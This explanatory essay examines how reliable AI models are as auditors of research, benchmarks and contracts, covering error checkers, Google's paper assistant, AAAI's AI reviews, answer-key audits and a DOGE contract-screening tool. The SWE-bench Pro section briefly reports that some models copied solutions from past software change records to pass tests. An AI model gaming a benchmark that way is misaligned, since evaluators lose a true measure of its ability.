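Holtdirk and colleagues found these mistakes by reviewing every effect size above 10, which flagged 20 of 6,300 runs, and they excluded all 20. But the same mistakes can produce smaller numbers. For a t statistic, their conversion amounts to

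d = 2t / √(degrees of freedom)

For the sleep study's t of 2.20 and 28 degrees of freedom, the approximation gives 0.83, slightly above the paper's 0.80. If the agent reports 1 degree of freedom instead of 28, the result is 4.40, which is far too large but still below the review threshold of 10. This mistake triggers a review only when t is above 5.

One such run can distort a study's average. Four runs with the correct value of 0.83 and one with 4.40 average 1.54, so the study would count as a failure even though the agent analysed the data correctly all five times. Using the median of the five runs would prevent this. The published totals don't show how many studies were affected, but the percentage within 0.05 may be somewhat too low for this reason.

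Another rule could make that percentage too high. Holtdirk and colleagues treated an effect size as negative only if the agent concluded that the effect was the opposite of the one claimed. If a paper reports d = 0.10 and the agent finds −0.10 but calls it inconclusive, the comparison would record the agent's result as +0.10, a perfect match. The rule also applied to the human analysts' results and should matter only for small effects.

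### How many of the mismatches were the model's fault

For 85% of studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 agreed on whether the effect size could be recovered. Given their overall recovery rates, GPT-5.5 must have recovered the effect size where Claude Opus 4.7 did not in about 12% of all studies. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to recover it in 76% of studies, so at least roughly a sixth of its failures came from its own choices or mistakes, unless GPT-5.5 matched some of the original results by luck.

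The true share could be much higher, because both models can make the same mistake. If their successes were unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 58% of studies. They agreed far more often, which means that some studies were hard for both, perhaps because the claim was ambiguous, the data came from new people, or the two models have similar weaknesses.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) reduced this uncertainty by using 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The researchers gave agents the data and a description of the methods from each paper, but withheld the code and masked the numbers in the results. Masking makes copying much harder than an instruction not to copy. The agents were quite successful overall, and the failures came from both agent errors and papers that did not describe their methods fully.

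Because people had verified these results, a failure was unlikely to mean that the published number was wrong. A paper can describe its method incompletely even if its code runs perfectly. That is a reason for a journal to ask the authors to explain their method better, but listing the paper as irreproducible would be unfair.

### Conference papers in machine learning

SAI Labs used AI agents to check papers that nobody had reproduced beforehand. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, the agents took the main claims from 168 papers chosen for talks at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), downloaded the supporting materials and re-ran experiments where possible. Of these papers, 92 had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers, and more than two claims in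 34. (Гоменюк gives the second threshold as more than two in every five claims, which is the same for a paper with exactly five.)

The low count of eight papers partly reflects the strict threshold. If a paper has five claims, reproducing more than 80% of them means reproducing all five. An agent with an independent 61% chance of reproducing each claim would reproduce all five in about 8% of such papers, even if every claim were true. That is close to the eight in 92 that SAI Labs found.

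If failures were independent, agents would have reproduced at least three of five claims in about 70% of papers, but SAI Labs' agents did so in only about 37%. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain papers. A missing dataset or failed software installation may have prevented an agent from testing any of a paper's claims, or some papers may have been unreliable.

Neither press account gives the share of failures caused by agent errors. The best available comparison is the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, in which 223 of the 299 labeled failed runs (about 75%) went wrong before the agent had produced a faithful result to compare with the paper's. Most of these look like agent errors, such as running the wrong experiment or not checking rewritten code.

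Some of the 223 failures had other causes. Several installations failed because the software was not available for the researchers' processors. For seven papers, the authors' released files gave a different setting from the paper. The agents were also weaker than the best available, so the 75% can't be applied directly to SAI Labs.

In the remaining 76 failures, the agents followed the method but got a different number. The cause might be a mistake in the paper, a subtle mistake by the agent or ordinary variation between training runs. Salunkhe and colleagues say they can't tell these causes apart, because no person repeated the experiments on the same computers.

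Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site alphaXiv organised a larger effort, which suggests that agents often disagree about the same paper. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and rated 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

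Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. When one team reproduces a claim and another reports that it is false, at least one has probably made a mistake, unless they tested it under different conditions. Different conditions are a plausible explanation, since some participants ran only small-scale tests. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the first 750 participants to apply would each receive $20 of computing credit. At the price Salunkhe and colleagues used, that buys ten hours on one high-end processor, less than half the average of about 25 hours they allowed for a single result.

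Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every reported falsification. SAI Labs could estimate its agents' share of the failures with less work by having people retry a random sample of them. If people reproduced 30 of 50 claims on which the agents had failed, at least about 60% of the failures would be due to the agents themselves or to limits on their time and computing power, with a 95% interval from 46% to 72%.

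## Scans of the literature and checking tools in use

Re-running a paper's analysis takes data, software and often hours of computing. Having a model read the paper and list its mistakes costs about a dollar or less, so people now do this for thousands of papers at a time. Nobody has a verified list of the errors in these papers, and people check few of the model's flags. The harm an incorrect flag does depends on whether it ends up in a statistic about a whole field, on a public website or in a private report to the authors.

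### How the GPT-5 checker works

For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 checker on 2,500 published papers. Of these, 1,600 came from ICLR and 500 from NeurIPS, two large AI conferences, and 400 from the journal TMLR. The checker works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculation or a table that contradicts the text.
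2. GPT-5 then rechecks each item, removes those it considers false, and marks a mistake as "potentially substantive" if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sorts the mistakes by whether they occur in mathematics, text, tables and figures, or cross-references.
4. GPT-5 proposes a correction or reports that there is no immediate fix.

The instructions exclude writing quality, novelty and choices about experimental design. A study could therefore get a clean result even if a badly chosen comparison group undermines its conclusion.

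Some of the mistakes are statistical. One paper defined an unbiased estimator as one that converges to the true value as the sample grows. That describes a consistent estimator, whereas an unbiased one is right on average at any sample size. Another paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. A third gave the size of a dataset as 30 million entries when it had about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from GPT-5's training.

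The checker raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper, and 54% of them concerned mathematics. Bianchi and colleagues report this as 4.66 mistakes per paper, but they confirmed only 83.2% of the flags they checked, which would leave about 3.9 real mistakes. If the checker also misses 40% of mistakes in published papers, as it did with planted errors, the true average would be about 6.5.

They also report that 99.2% of papers had at least one flag. At the measured precision, the average paper gets about 0.8 false flags, so a paper with no mistakes would still have a roughly even chance of being flagged. The 99.2% therefore doesn't measure how many papers contain a mistake, though most probably do, since papers typically have four or five flags and most flags are right.

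### How people verified the sample

Bianchi and colleagues measured precision on 60 of the 2,500 papers, all drawn from those with at least one potentially substantive flag, so precision may be different in the rest. They also judged their own tool's flags, which gives them some reason to be lenient. But a mistake in a formula leaves less room for leniency than a complaint about vague writing, and some of the checking was thorough. For one flag about a faulty proof, the reviewer constructed two small graphs that disproved the published theorem.

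Severity was harder to agree on. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker labelled 76 substantive and the human reviewers labelled 86 substantive, but they agreed on only 62, and the checker labelled the reviewers' other 24 minor. The published shares of papers with a potentially substantive mistake (23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% at TMLR) depend on those labels, and Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about the exact counts.

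Many false flags came from software that converts PDFs to text. In one paper, the authors correctly wrote that an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The conversion dropped the square root, and the checker flagged the resulting 1/n as a mistake. Someone with the original PDF can dismiss such a flag in seconds, but it still counts in an automated total that nobody checks.

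The checker found 66.7% of the planted errors in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in text and 53.8% in cross-references. With only 90 planted errors across four categories, these differences could be due to chance.

The proposed corrections were less reliable than the flags. For 240 confirmed mistakes, the checker suggested 207 fixes, of which 157 were right. That is 75.8% of the suggested fixes and 65% of the mistakes, but the abstract incorrectly gives 75.8% as the share of identified mistakes that were correctly fixed.

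### Whether NeurIPS papers really contain more mistakes

The result most likely to attract attention is the increase over time.

| Venue | Period | Flags per paper at the start | Flags per paper at the end | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2021 to 2025 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 0.53 |
| ICLR | 2018 to 2025 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 0.16 |
| TMLR | 2022/23 to 2025 | 5.0 | 5.5 | about 0.2 |

Chance can't explain the 55% increase at NeurIPS. With about 100 papers per year, the difference of 2.1 flags is roughly seven times its standard error, judging from the spread across all 2,500 papers. TMLR's increase is only about twice its standard error, so it is much less certain.

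Longer files probably explain part of the increase at NeurIPS. The conference did not require authors to put their appendices in the main PDF until 2024–2025, while ICLR has generally asked for this all along. Many of the later NeurIPS files therefore have extra pages of proofs and tables in which the checker can find mistakes. The much slower increase at ICLR fits this explanation. At ICLR's rate, NeurIPS would have gained about 0.6 flags per paper in four years, less than a third of the actual increase.

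Bianchi and colleagues tested whether appendices explained the rise by running the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The average number of flags still rose, as did the share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake, so appendices can't be the whole explanation. The 55% figure comes from the full files, however, and shouldn't be quoted as if it applied to the first ten pages alone. The ten-page limit also doesn't control for how much is on each page. If authors now fit more equations and results on a page, flags per page will rise even if each equation is as likely to be right as before.

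Changes in PDF format could make the increase look smaller or larger than it is. Bianchi and colleagues left out older NeurIPS papers because their PDFs cause more conversion errors. If the 2021 files still convert somewhat worse than recent ones, they would have more false flags, and the real increase would be larger than it looks. Newer papers might instead have more complicated tables and algorithm boxes, which would have the opposite effect.

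The checker used the same model for every year, so improvements in AI can't explain the increase. But the model may treat old and new papers differently. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024, about a year before the 2025 conference. GPT-5 may have learned the older papers and their notation well in training, and it could mistake a recent dataset or method for an error. Google's researchers report that their own checking tool had trouble with outdated knowledge.

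This effect would have to be large to account for the whole increase. If 83.2% of the 2021 flags are right, papers from that year had about 3.2 real mistakes each. The 2025 papers average 5.9 flags, so only about 54% of those could be right if the number of real mistakes per paper stayed the same. The validation sample is too small to rule this out, because it would contain only about 14 NeurIPS papers, or fewer than three per year. Checking 50 flags from 2021 and 50 from 2025, each from a different paper, would probably reveal a fall that large. The reviewers should not know which year each flag comes from.

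The checker could also be better at catching the mistakes that recent authors make. Planting the same kinds of error in papers from 2021 and 2025 would test that.

A real increase is plausible. NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, according to figures collected by Jayaram and colleagues, so authors and reviewers may well have had less time per paper. Recent NeurIPS papers probably contain more mistakes that GPT-5 can detect, partly because they contain more material to check. No one yet knows whether a given equation or table is more likely to be wrong than one from 2021.

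### The black plastic spatula

Some projects publish their flags paper by paper. Two of the best known began after a 2024 study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils and other household items. The study gave the daily limit for one of these chemicals as 42,000 nanograms, but the correct product of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight and 60 kilograms is 420,000. Its exposure estimate therefore looked close to the limit when it was less than a tenth of it.

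After someone noticed the missing zero, at least two AI specialists pointed out that a chatbot could sometimes catch it with a simple prompt like "carefully check the math in this paper". Steve Newman, a San Francisco entrepreneur, suggested trying this at scale, and volunteers soon joined him, according to *The AI Paper Proofers*, an article from the science foundation FQxI. The Black Spatula Project says it aims to find out how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are, and which models and prompts work best.

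The error was an easy test case in one respect. The paper printed both the numbers being multiplied and their product, so a model could catch the error without the data or any knowledge of flame retardants.

According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, the Black Spatula Project had analysed about 500 papers, at 15 cents to several dollars each. The volunteers were still comparing prompts on papers with known errors, using models such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, which are now well out of date. The article gives a false alarm rate of around 10%.

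Like other false-positive rates, that figure could be the share of flags that were wrong or the share of error-free papers that the project flagged. If it is the share of wrong flags, it would probably be higher on ordinary papers, because the project used papers with known errors. If it is the share of error-free papers flagged, most flags on ordinary papers could still be wrong.

### Publishing flags before anyone checks them

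The YesNoError project analysed more than 37,000 papers in its first two months, according to heise online. Several agents based on o1 examine each paper in parallel for particular types of error, and a language model combines their results. The project lists papers with apparent errors on its website, but people had not yet checked most of them when heise online reported on it.

If a tenth of the 37,000 papers were flagged and an expert needed an hour to check each flagged paper, the work would take 3,700 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. It would also require experts in many fields.

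A wrong flag can damage an author's reputation. A reader who sees a colleague's paper on a list of errors may not check whether it contains a misprinted reference, a false result or no error at all. The authors may not know that their paper is listed, and if the flag is later withdrawn, not everyone who saw it will find out. German psychologists raised a similar complaint about statcheck's public reports in 2016, even though those reports included a calculation that anyone could repeat.

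Flags can also be used for purposes nobody tested them for. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that researchers have a history of taking markers of credibility out of context, and that AI tools for evaluating science are particularly prone to this. A list meant to show volunteers where to look could easily be used to compare job candidates or journals. Someone with many long, mathematical papers would then look more careless than someone with a few short ones.

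The developers accept that people have to check the flags. Newman has called finding enough experts the biggest bottleneck for his project. YesNoError planned to work with ResearchHub, a publishing platform that pays people in its own cryptocurrency for tasks such as reviewing papers. Payment might attract more reviewers, but unless the project also checks their work, it could encourage them to rush and confirm whatever the model wrote.

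Neither plan protects an author whose paper is already on the list. Developers could send each flag to the authors first and publish it only after a person has confirmed it. Bianchi and colleagues avoid the problem in their article by paraphrasing the faulty passages and giving only the conference, year and topic.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) sends its flags only to the authors, before they submit their work. Jayaram and colleagues built it to address two weaknesses of using one model to read a long paper. Checking a proof can require more intermediate reasoning than the model can write out in one session. Running the model many times adds false flags and may recheck some pages while neglecting others.

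PAT first has an agent divide the paper into groups of related pages, such as those containing a theorem and its proof in the appendix. The groups may overlap, and their pages don't have to be consecutive. The agent then assigns each group a light, medium or high level of computation, depending on how dense and difficult the material is. Other agents examine one group each, with the whole paper available for context. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates, and uses Google search to catch invented papers or theorems.

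The sleep study's method section, results table and appendix listing who missed a session could form one group, because the number of participants should match in all three. A short introduction would need much less computation. If the agent put the appendix in a different group, the reviewing agents could still consult it, but they might not compare the numbers as closely.

Google offered PAT to authors before the deadlines of two conferences. In November 2025, it ran a version specialised for mathematical proofs at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. A broader version, which also checked experiments, ran at ICML from 14 to 26 January 2026. It gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, taking about 30 minutes per paper on average. Reviewers and conference organisers did not see the feedback.

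Both versions ran on an advanced form of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The high score on known errors in mathematics came from a later test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't measure what the authors at the two conferences received.

### What the authors reported

Google reported the ICML survey twice. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives results from 869 responses, while the later paper on PAT uses 733. The STOC figures below also come from the later paper.

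| | ICML, retrospective | ICML, paper on PAT | STOC, paper on PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 869 | 733 | 124 |
| Would use PAT again | 92.1% | 92.1% | 97% |
| Found it very or mostly helpful | 73.3% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | not given | 64.8% | 55.8% |
| Reported a significant theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 35.4% | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Ran new experiments | 31% | 31% | not given |

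The two ICML figures for helpfulness are inconsistent. The retrospective reports 73.3% of 869 responses, or about 637 people, while the paper reports 90.7% of 733, or about 665. Leaving out some responses can't explain the difference, because the smaller group contains more satisfied people than the larger one. The paper may have counted a wider range of answers as "helpful", or one of the percentages may be wrong.

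The two sources also differ on which respondents the percentages cover. In the retrospective, the 35.4% for theory gaps covers only authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% covers only those with experimental results. The paper on PAT treats both as shares of all ICML respondents. The retrospective's description makes more sense, since a paper without theory can't have a theory gap.

These reports of repairs are better evidence than the satisfaction scores. Authors know their proofs well, and few would spend more than an hour on a false alarm and then call it a significant gap. PAT led one author to a serious bug that required changing or adding seven or eight pages. The tool found real errors, some of which the authors had overlooked for months.

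About 35% of ICML respondents and 44% of STOC respondents did not rate the tool's feedback as mostly or entirely factual, yet more than 90% of each group would use it again. These results are compatible because an author can quickly dismiss a false flag about their own proof and still gain a lot from one correct flag. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that STOC authors filtered out the tool's mistakes about notation and figures. Someone who did not write the paper would find such mistakes much harder to filter out.

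### What a survey of willing users can show

At ICML, authors chose whether to submit a paper to PAT and then whether to answer the survey. If each response concerned a different paper, the 869 responses cover about 19% of the 4,500 papers. About 800 respondents would use the tool again. The true share could range from 18%, if no nonrespondents would use it again, to 98%, if all of them would. It is surely far above 18%, but we can't tell from the survey where in that range it falls.

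The same gap affects the 35.4% figure. Authors who had avoided an embarrassing error had a good reason to respond, while those who received only a list of typos may not have bothered. The STOC results published by Cohen-Addad and Woodruff come from an even more selected group, because they include only respondents who agreed to have their feedback published.

Authors can report only the errors they learned about, so a higher response rate wouldn't show how many errors PAT missed. It also wouldn't show how many they would have found without PAT, or with an ordinary chatbot. ICML offered the tool to anyone whose account on its submission site was more than a month old, so there was no comparison group. ICML could measure the tool's effect much better by giving the feedback to a random half of interested authors and then having experts look for errors in both groups' papers.

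Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that early feedback could also make reviewing harder, because removing a weak paper's obvious mistakes may make it look stronger than it is and its remaining problems harder to recognise.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The AI conference AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. This didn't depend on authors volunteering. Biswas and colleagues generated the AI reviews with GPT-5 in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, and could run Python code in the evaluations and correctness stages. It then drafted a review, compared the draft with the paper and revised it.

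Survey respondents at AAAI were less enthusiastic than PAT's users at ICML. Of those who answered questions about the AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. This may be partly because PAT's users had asked for feedback, but the surveys aren't directly comparable, since many AAAI respondents were reviewers rather than authors, and criticism is more welcome before a deadline than during the decision on a paper.

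Respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. These ratings are opinions, and nobody checked the errors themselves. Self-selection also matters, because only 575 responses about AI reviews came from authors.

To measure error detection directly, Biswas and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. They compared the full system with a single prompt to write a review.

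| Type of planted error | Number | Found with one prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The system found three quarters of the evaluation errors, such as missing comparisons or misinterpreted results, which are among the closest to what a statistical auditor looks for. As with the long prompt in the test on 30 preprints, the extra stages would probably add less on ordinary papers than they did here, because the types of planted error match the five stages exactly.

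Some of the missed errors may not have been worth reporting. Two people independently inspected 35 of the planted errors. They agreed that 22 were valid errors that a reviewer should raise and that nine were too minor, and they disagreed about four. For presentation and significance, the two types the system found least often, both accepted three of seven. The 63.9% could therefore understate how well the system finds errors that matter, though 35 examples are too few to correct it confidently.

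One result suggests that a system can find errors but leave them out when it writes its review. The stage devoted to significance identified 53.3% of the errors of that type, but only 44.8% appeared in the final review. For an audit, it would be worth keeping the notes from each stage.

The test included no clean copies, so it doesn't show how often they would be falsely flagged. During the conference itself, a separate model screened the finished reviews for offensive language, bias, missing sections and details that revealed an author's identity. It did not receive the papers, so it couldn't tell whether a criticism was true. Biswas and colleagues did check the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found only one error, a real paper listed under the wrong venue. That result is impressive, but checking that a cited paper exists is much easier than checking a claim about a method.

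### How many flags lead to corrections

Journals could judge these tools better if they knew how often a flag leads to a published correction. None of the studies of the GPT-5 checker, PAT or the AAAI system reports this rate. The closest evidence is the repairs that authors described to Google before submitting, and the 13.8% of AAAI reviewers and committee members who said the AI review changed their view of a paper.

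A low correction rate would not necessarily mean that the flags were wrong. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 flags and found that 83% were accurate, but only 86 concerned mistakes that the human reviewers considered substantive. If journals corrected all of those and no others, 27% of flags would lead to a correction. The actual rate would probably be lower, since authors may not reply and editors may not want to reopen an old paper.

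A correction rate is informative only if the journal records what happened to each flag, including whether anyone checked it, whether the authors accepted it, and whether the mistake changed a result. Otherwise, a false flag and a correct flag that the authors ignored would both count as "no correction".

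## Audits of benchmarks, contracts and company metrics

When a model wrongly flags a published paper, the paper stays in print and its authors can reply. Other audits feed more directly into a decision or a published number. Models have helped decide which benchmarks AI companies trust and which government contracts officials considered cancelling, and one AI company now uses its own models to rate how much of its research those models lead.

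A well-documented case can show how an error arose and sometimes which check would have caught it. Cases like these can't establish how often such audits go wrong, because each became public when someone published or leaked the audit, and nobody counts the audits that stay private.

### Answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduces a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 very hard questions across dozens of subjects. The answers are short or multiple-choice, so the accuracy of a model's score depends on the answer key being right.

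FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in the answer key when it tried one of its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025 it published an audit of the 321 such questions that have no images. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used an agent called Crow together with independent subject experts. They found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation.

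FutureHouse put the contradicted share at 29%, with a 95% interval of ±3.7 percentage points. That interval is puzzling because there is no sampling error if the audit covered all 321 questions, and if the 321 are a sample from a larger pool, the usual formula gives about ±5 points. Neither interval accounts for mistakes by Crow or the experts.

An answer contradicted by a published paper may still be correct, because the paper may be mistaken or describe different conditions. In SPOT, o3 reported a false contradiction between two acid concentrations that applied to different conditions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* calls the answers incorrect or misleading, a somewhat stronger claim than FutureHouse's.

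A high error rate is still plausible because of how the organisers chose the questions. They wanted questions that leading models failed, and a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong on any question whose key is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and models get 80% of the sound ones right. Removing every question that the models pass leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones. This filtering alone raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%.

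Such a filter makes it more important to check the remaining questions carefully. The Decoder reports that the benchmark's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. If 29% of the answer keys are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 71% on these questions. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set as an alternative.

### Why the organisers found 18%

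After the audit, the organisers revised their preprint and reported their own check, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset of the questions. The organisers added that a different rule for counting the experts' verdicts, close to FutureHouse's approach, would raise that figure to 25%. By their account, the counting rule explains about 7 of the 11 percentage points between their estimate and FutureHouse's.

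The rule for combining experts' objections can greatly change how many correct answers fail a check. Suppose each expert mistakenly objects to 3% of correct answers, independently of the others. If one expert decides, 3% of correct answers fail. With three experts, about 9% fail if one objection is enough, and about 0.3% fail if at least two experts must object.

The remaining 4 points could be due to chance or to the different questions and evidence. The organisers measured disagreement among experts, while FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published research. 18% seems the safer estimate of how many answers are plainly wrong. The higher figure matters more for deciding which questions to use, since a question that divides qualified experts is a poor test even if its answer key is right.

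### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark that uses hidden tests as its answer key. A model receives a description of a change to real software and passes if its code satisfies the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark with serious flaws. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

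OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents based on Codex then investigated each of these tasks several times. The agents could open the project's files and run the tests, so they could check whether the surrounding code clarified a vague instruction. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks.

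| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all 731 tasks where the tests checked too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. Some tests were too strict. For example, a task might ask for a function that removes duplicate entries, while the hidden test requires the name "dedupe_rows", which the instructions never mention. Other tasks left out a requirement or pointed the model toward the wrong behaviour. Tests that checked too little instead raised scores by letting incomplete solutions pass.

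The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' on the type of fault in 74% of cases. The engineers also called more tasks broken, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the agents and the researcher were cautious. That may be right, but every task the engineers saw had already failed a filter, and they could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. Either could have made them more willing to call a task broken. If they had also reviewed some tasks that passed the filter, OpenAI could have seen how often they called those broken.

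It would also have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks. If 10% of those are broken too, the engineers' total rises from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. The 30% is therefore closer to a minimum than a best estimate, provided the verdicts on the 286 are correct. Checking a random sample of 50 unflagged tasks would have taken little work and narrowed the uncertainty. If none of the 50 were broken, the rate among the 445 would probably be below about 6%.

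The published scores also suggest that something was wrong. The success rate of leading models on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that checked too little could explain about 69 of those passes. At least 36 others were on tasks with a different main fault, which would often make a correct solution fail.

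Models may have guessed some of the missing details. They may also have had access to the answers, so a high score may reflect that access as much as skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the record of past changes to the software.

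### How a model misread Veterans Affairs contracts

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. His task was to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The VA had about 76,000 contracts, and President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review theirs. On his second day, Lavingia wrote the first version of a tool for the task, partly with AI, and he called the contracts it picked out "munchable".

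The tool used an OpenAI model in two passes, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then to classify the contract as munchable or not. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts from a source, and reported in June 2025 that the model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each. Some of those contracts were worth as little as $35,000.

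In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica traced the errors to the tool passing the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document. (ProPublica equates this to about 2,500 words, but in ordinary English it would be nearer 1,700.) Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. Experts pointed out that OpenAI models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

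In some cases, the tool gave the model an outdated version of the contract with a much larger value, which the model may have copied correctly. In others, the model picked an irrelevant number from the page. ProPublica calls the values hallucinated, but supplying the wrong document and misreading the right one are different errors that need different fixes. Neither explains why the same $34 million appeared so often. The figure may have come from standard wording shared by many contracts.

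Sorting the list by value would have quickly exposed the problem. About 1,100 contracts at exactly $34 million each add up to about $37 billion, and contracts for unrelated services are unlikely to all cost the same. Using a model to extract the values was also largely unnecessary, since public databases such as USASpending already listed them.

Lavingia says that VA staff later corrected the values, in which case this error may have done little damage. ProPublica does not report any cancellation that resulted from a misread value. Decisions about which contracts were "munchable" are harder to correct because no database lists the right answers.

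### The instructions behind the flags

The prompt's main instruction was to flag contracts that did not directly support patient care. Its opening lines, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, exempted healthcare computer systems that directly supported it. The prompt did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits", and it gave the model no information about how the VA works or which contracts the law requires.

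ProPublica found that the model had flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. The reasons in its output were that an internet connection was several steps removed from clinical care and that VA staff could probably provide it. The model applied its instructions reasonably, but the instructions were flawed, because a hospital can't treat patients for long without many services that don't involve treating anyone, including internet access. A better model with the same instructions could have flagged the same contracts.

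Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model recorded "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract, then flagged the contract on the grounds that it had no evidence of direct clinical support. But the contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. An AI auditor needs to be able to answer "not enough information" and should send such cases to a person without a recommendation.

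The prompt also became more aggressive over time. ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to an earlier mistake dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia said someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Such changes can raise recall, but if nobody also corrects the false flags, precision can fall far without anyone noticing. Having VA staff review 50 randomly chosen flags after each change would have given some warning.

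The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. This overlap doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations. Lavingia says people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it, and the VA says its contracting experts and senior staff conducted multiple reviews.

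It is uncertain how much protection those reviews gave. VA employees told ProPublica that earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. An internal email limited their justification to 255 characters. If reviewers worked under similar limits later, many would have had little chance to overturn a wrong flag.

The full list of cancellations, which would help in assessing the tool, is in dispute. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655, ProPublica later reported, and lawmakers complained that the department's lists were incomplete and inaccurate. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans, according to ProPublica. Measuring the tool's precision would take more than a complete list, because someone would also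 have to judge whether each flagged contract was unnecessary.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

The VA tool produced a list of contracts that outsiders could check one by one, but a company's summary of its own work is harder to examine. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. It presented the figure as a way to show the public how far AI is building its own successors.

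The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, described as "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the measurement on Slack messages and other internal records.

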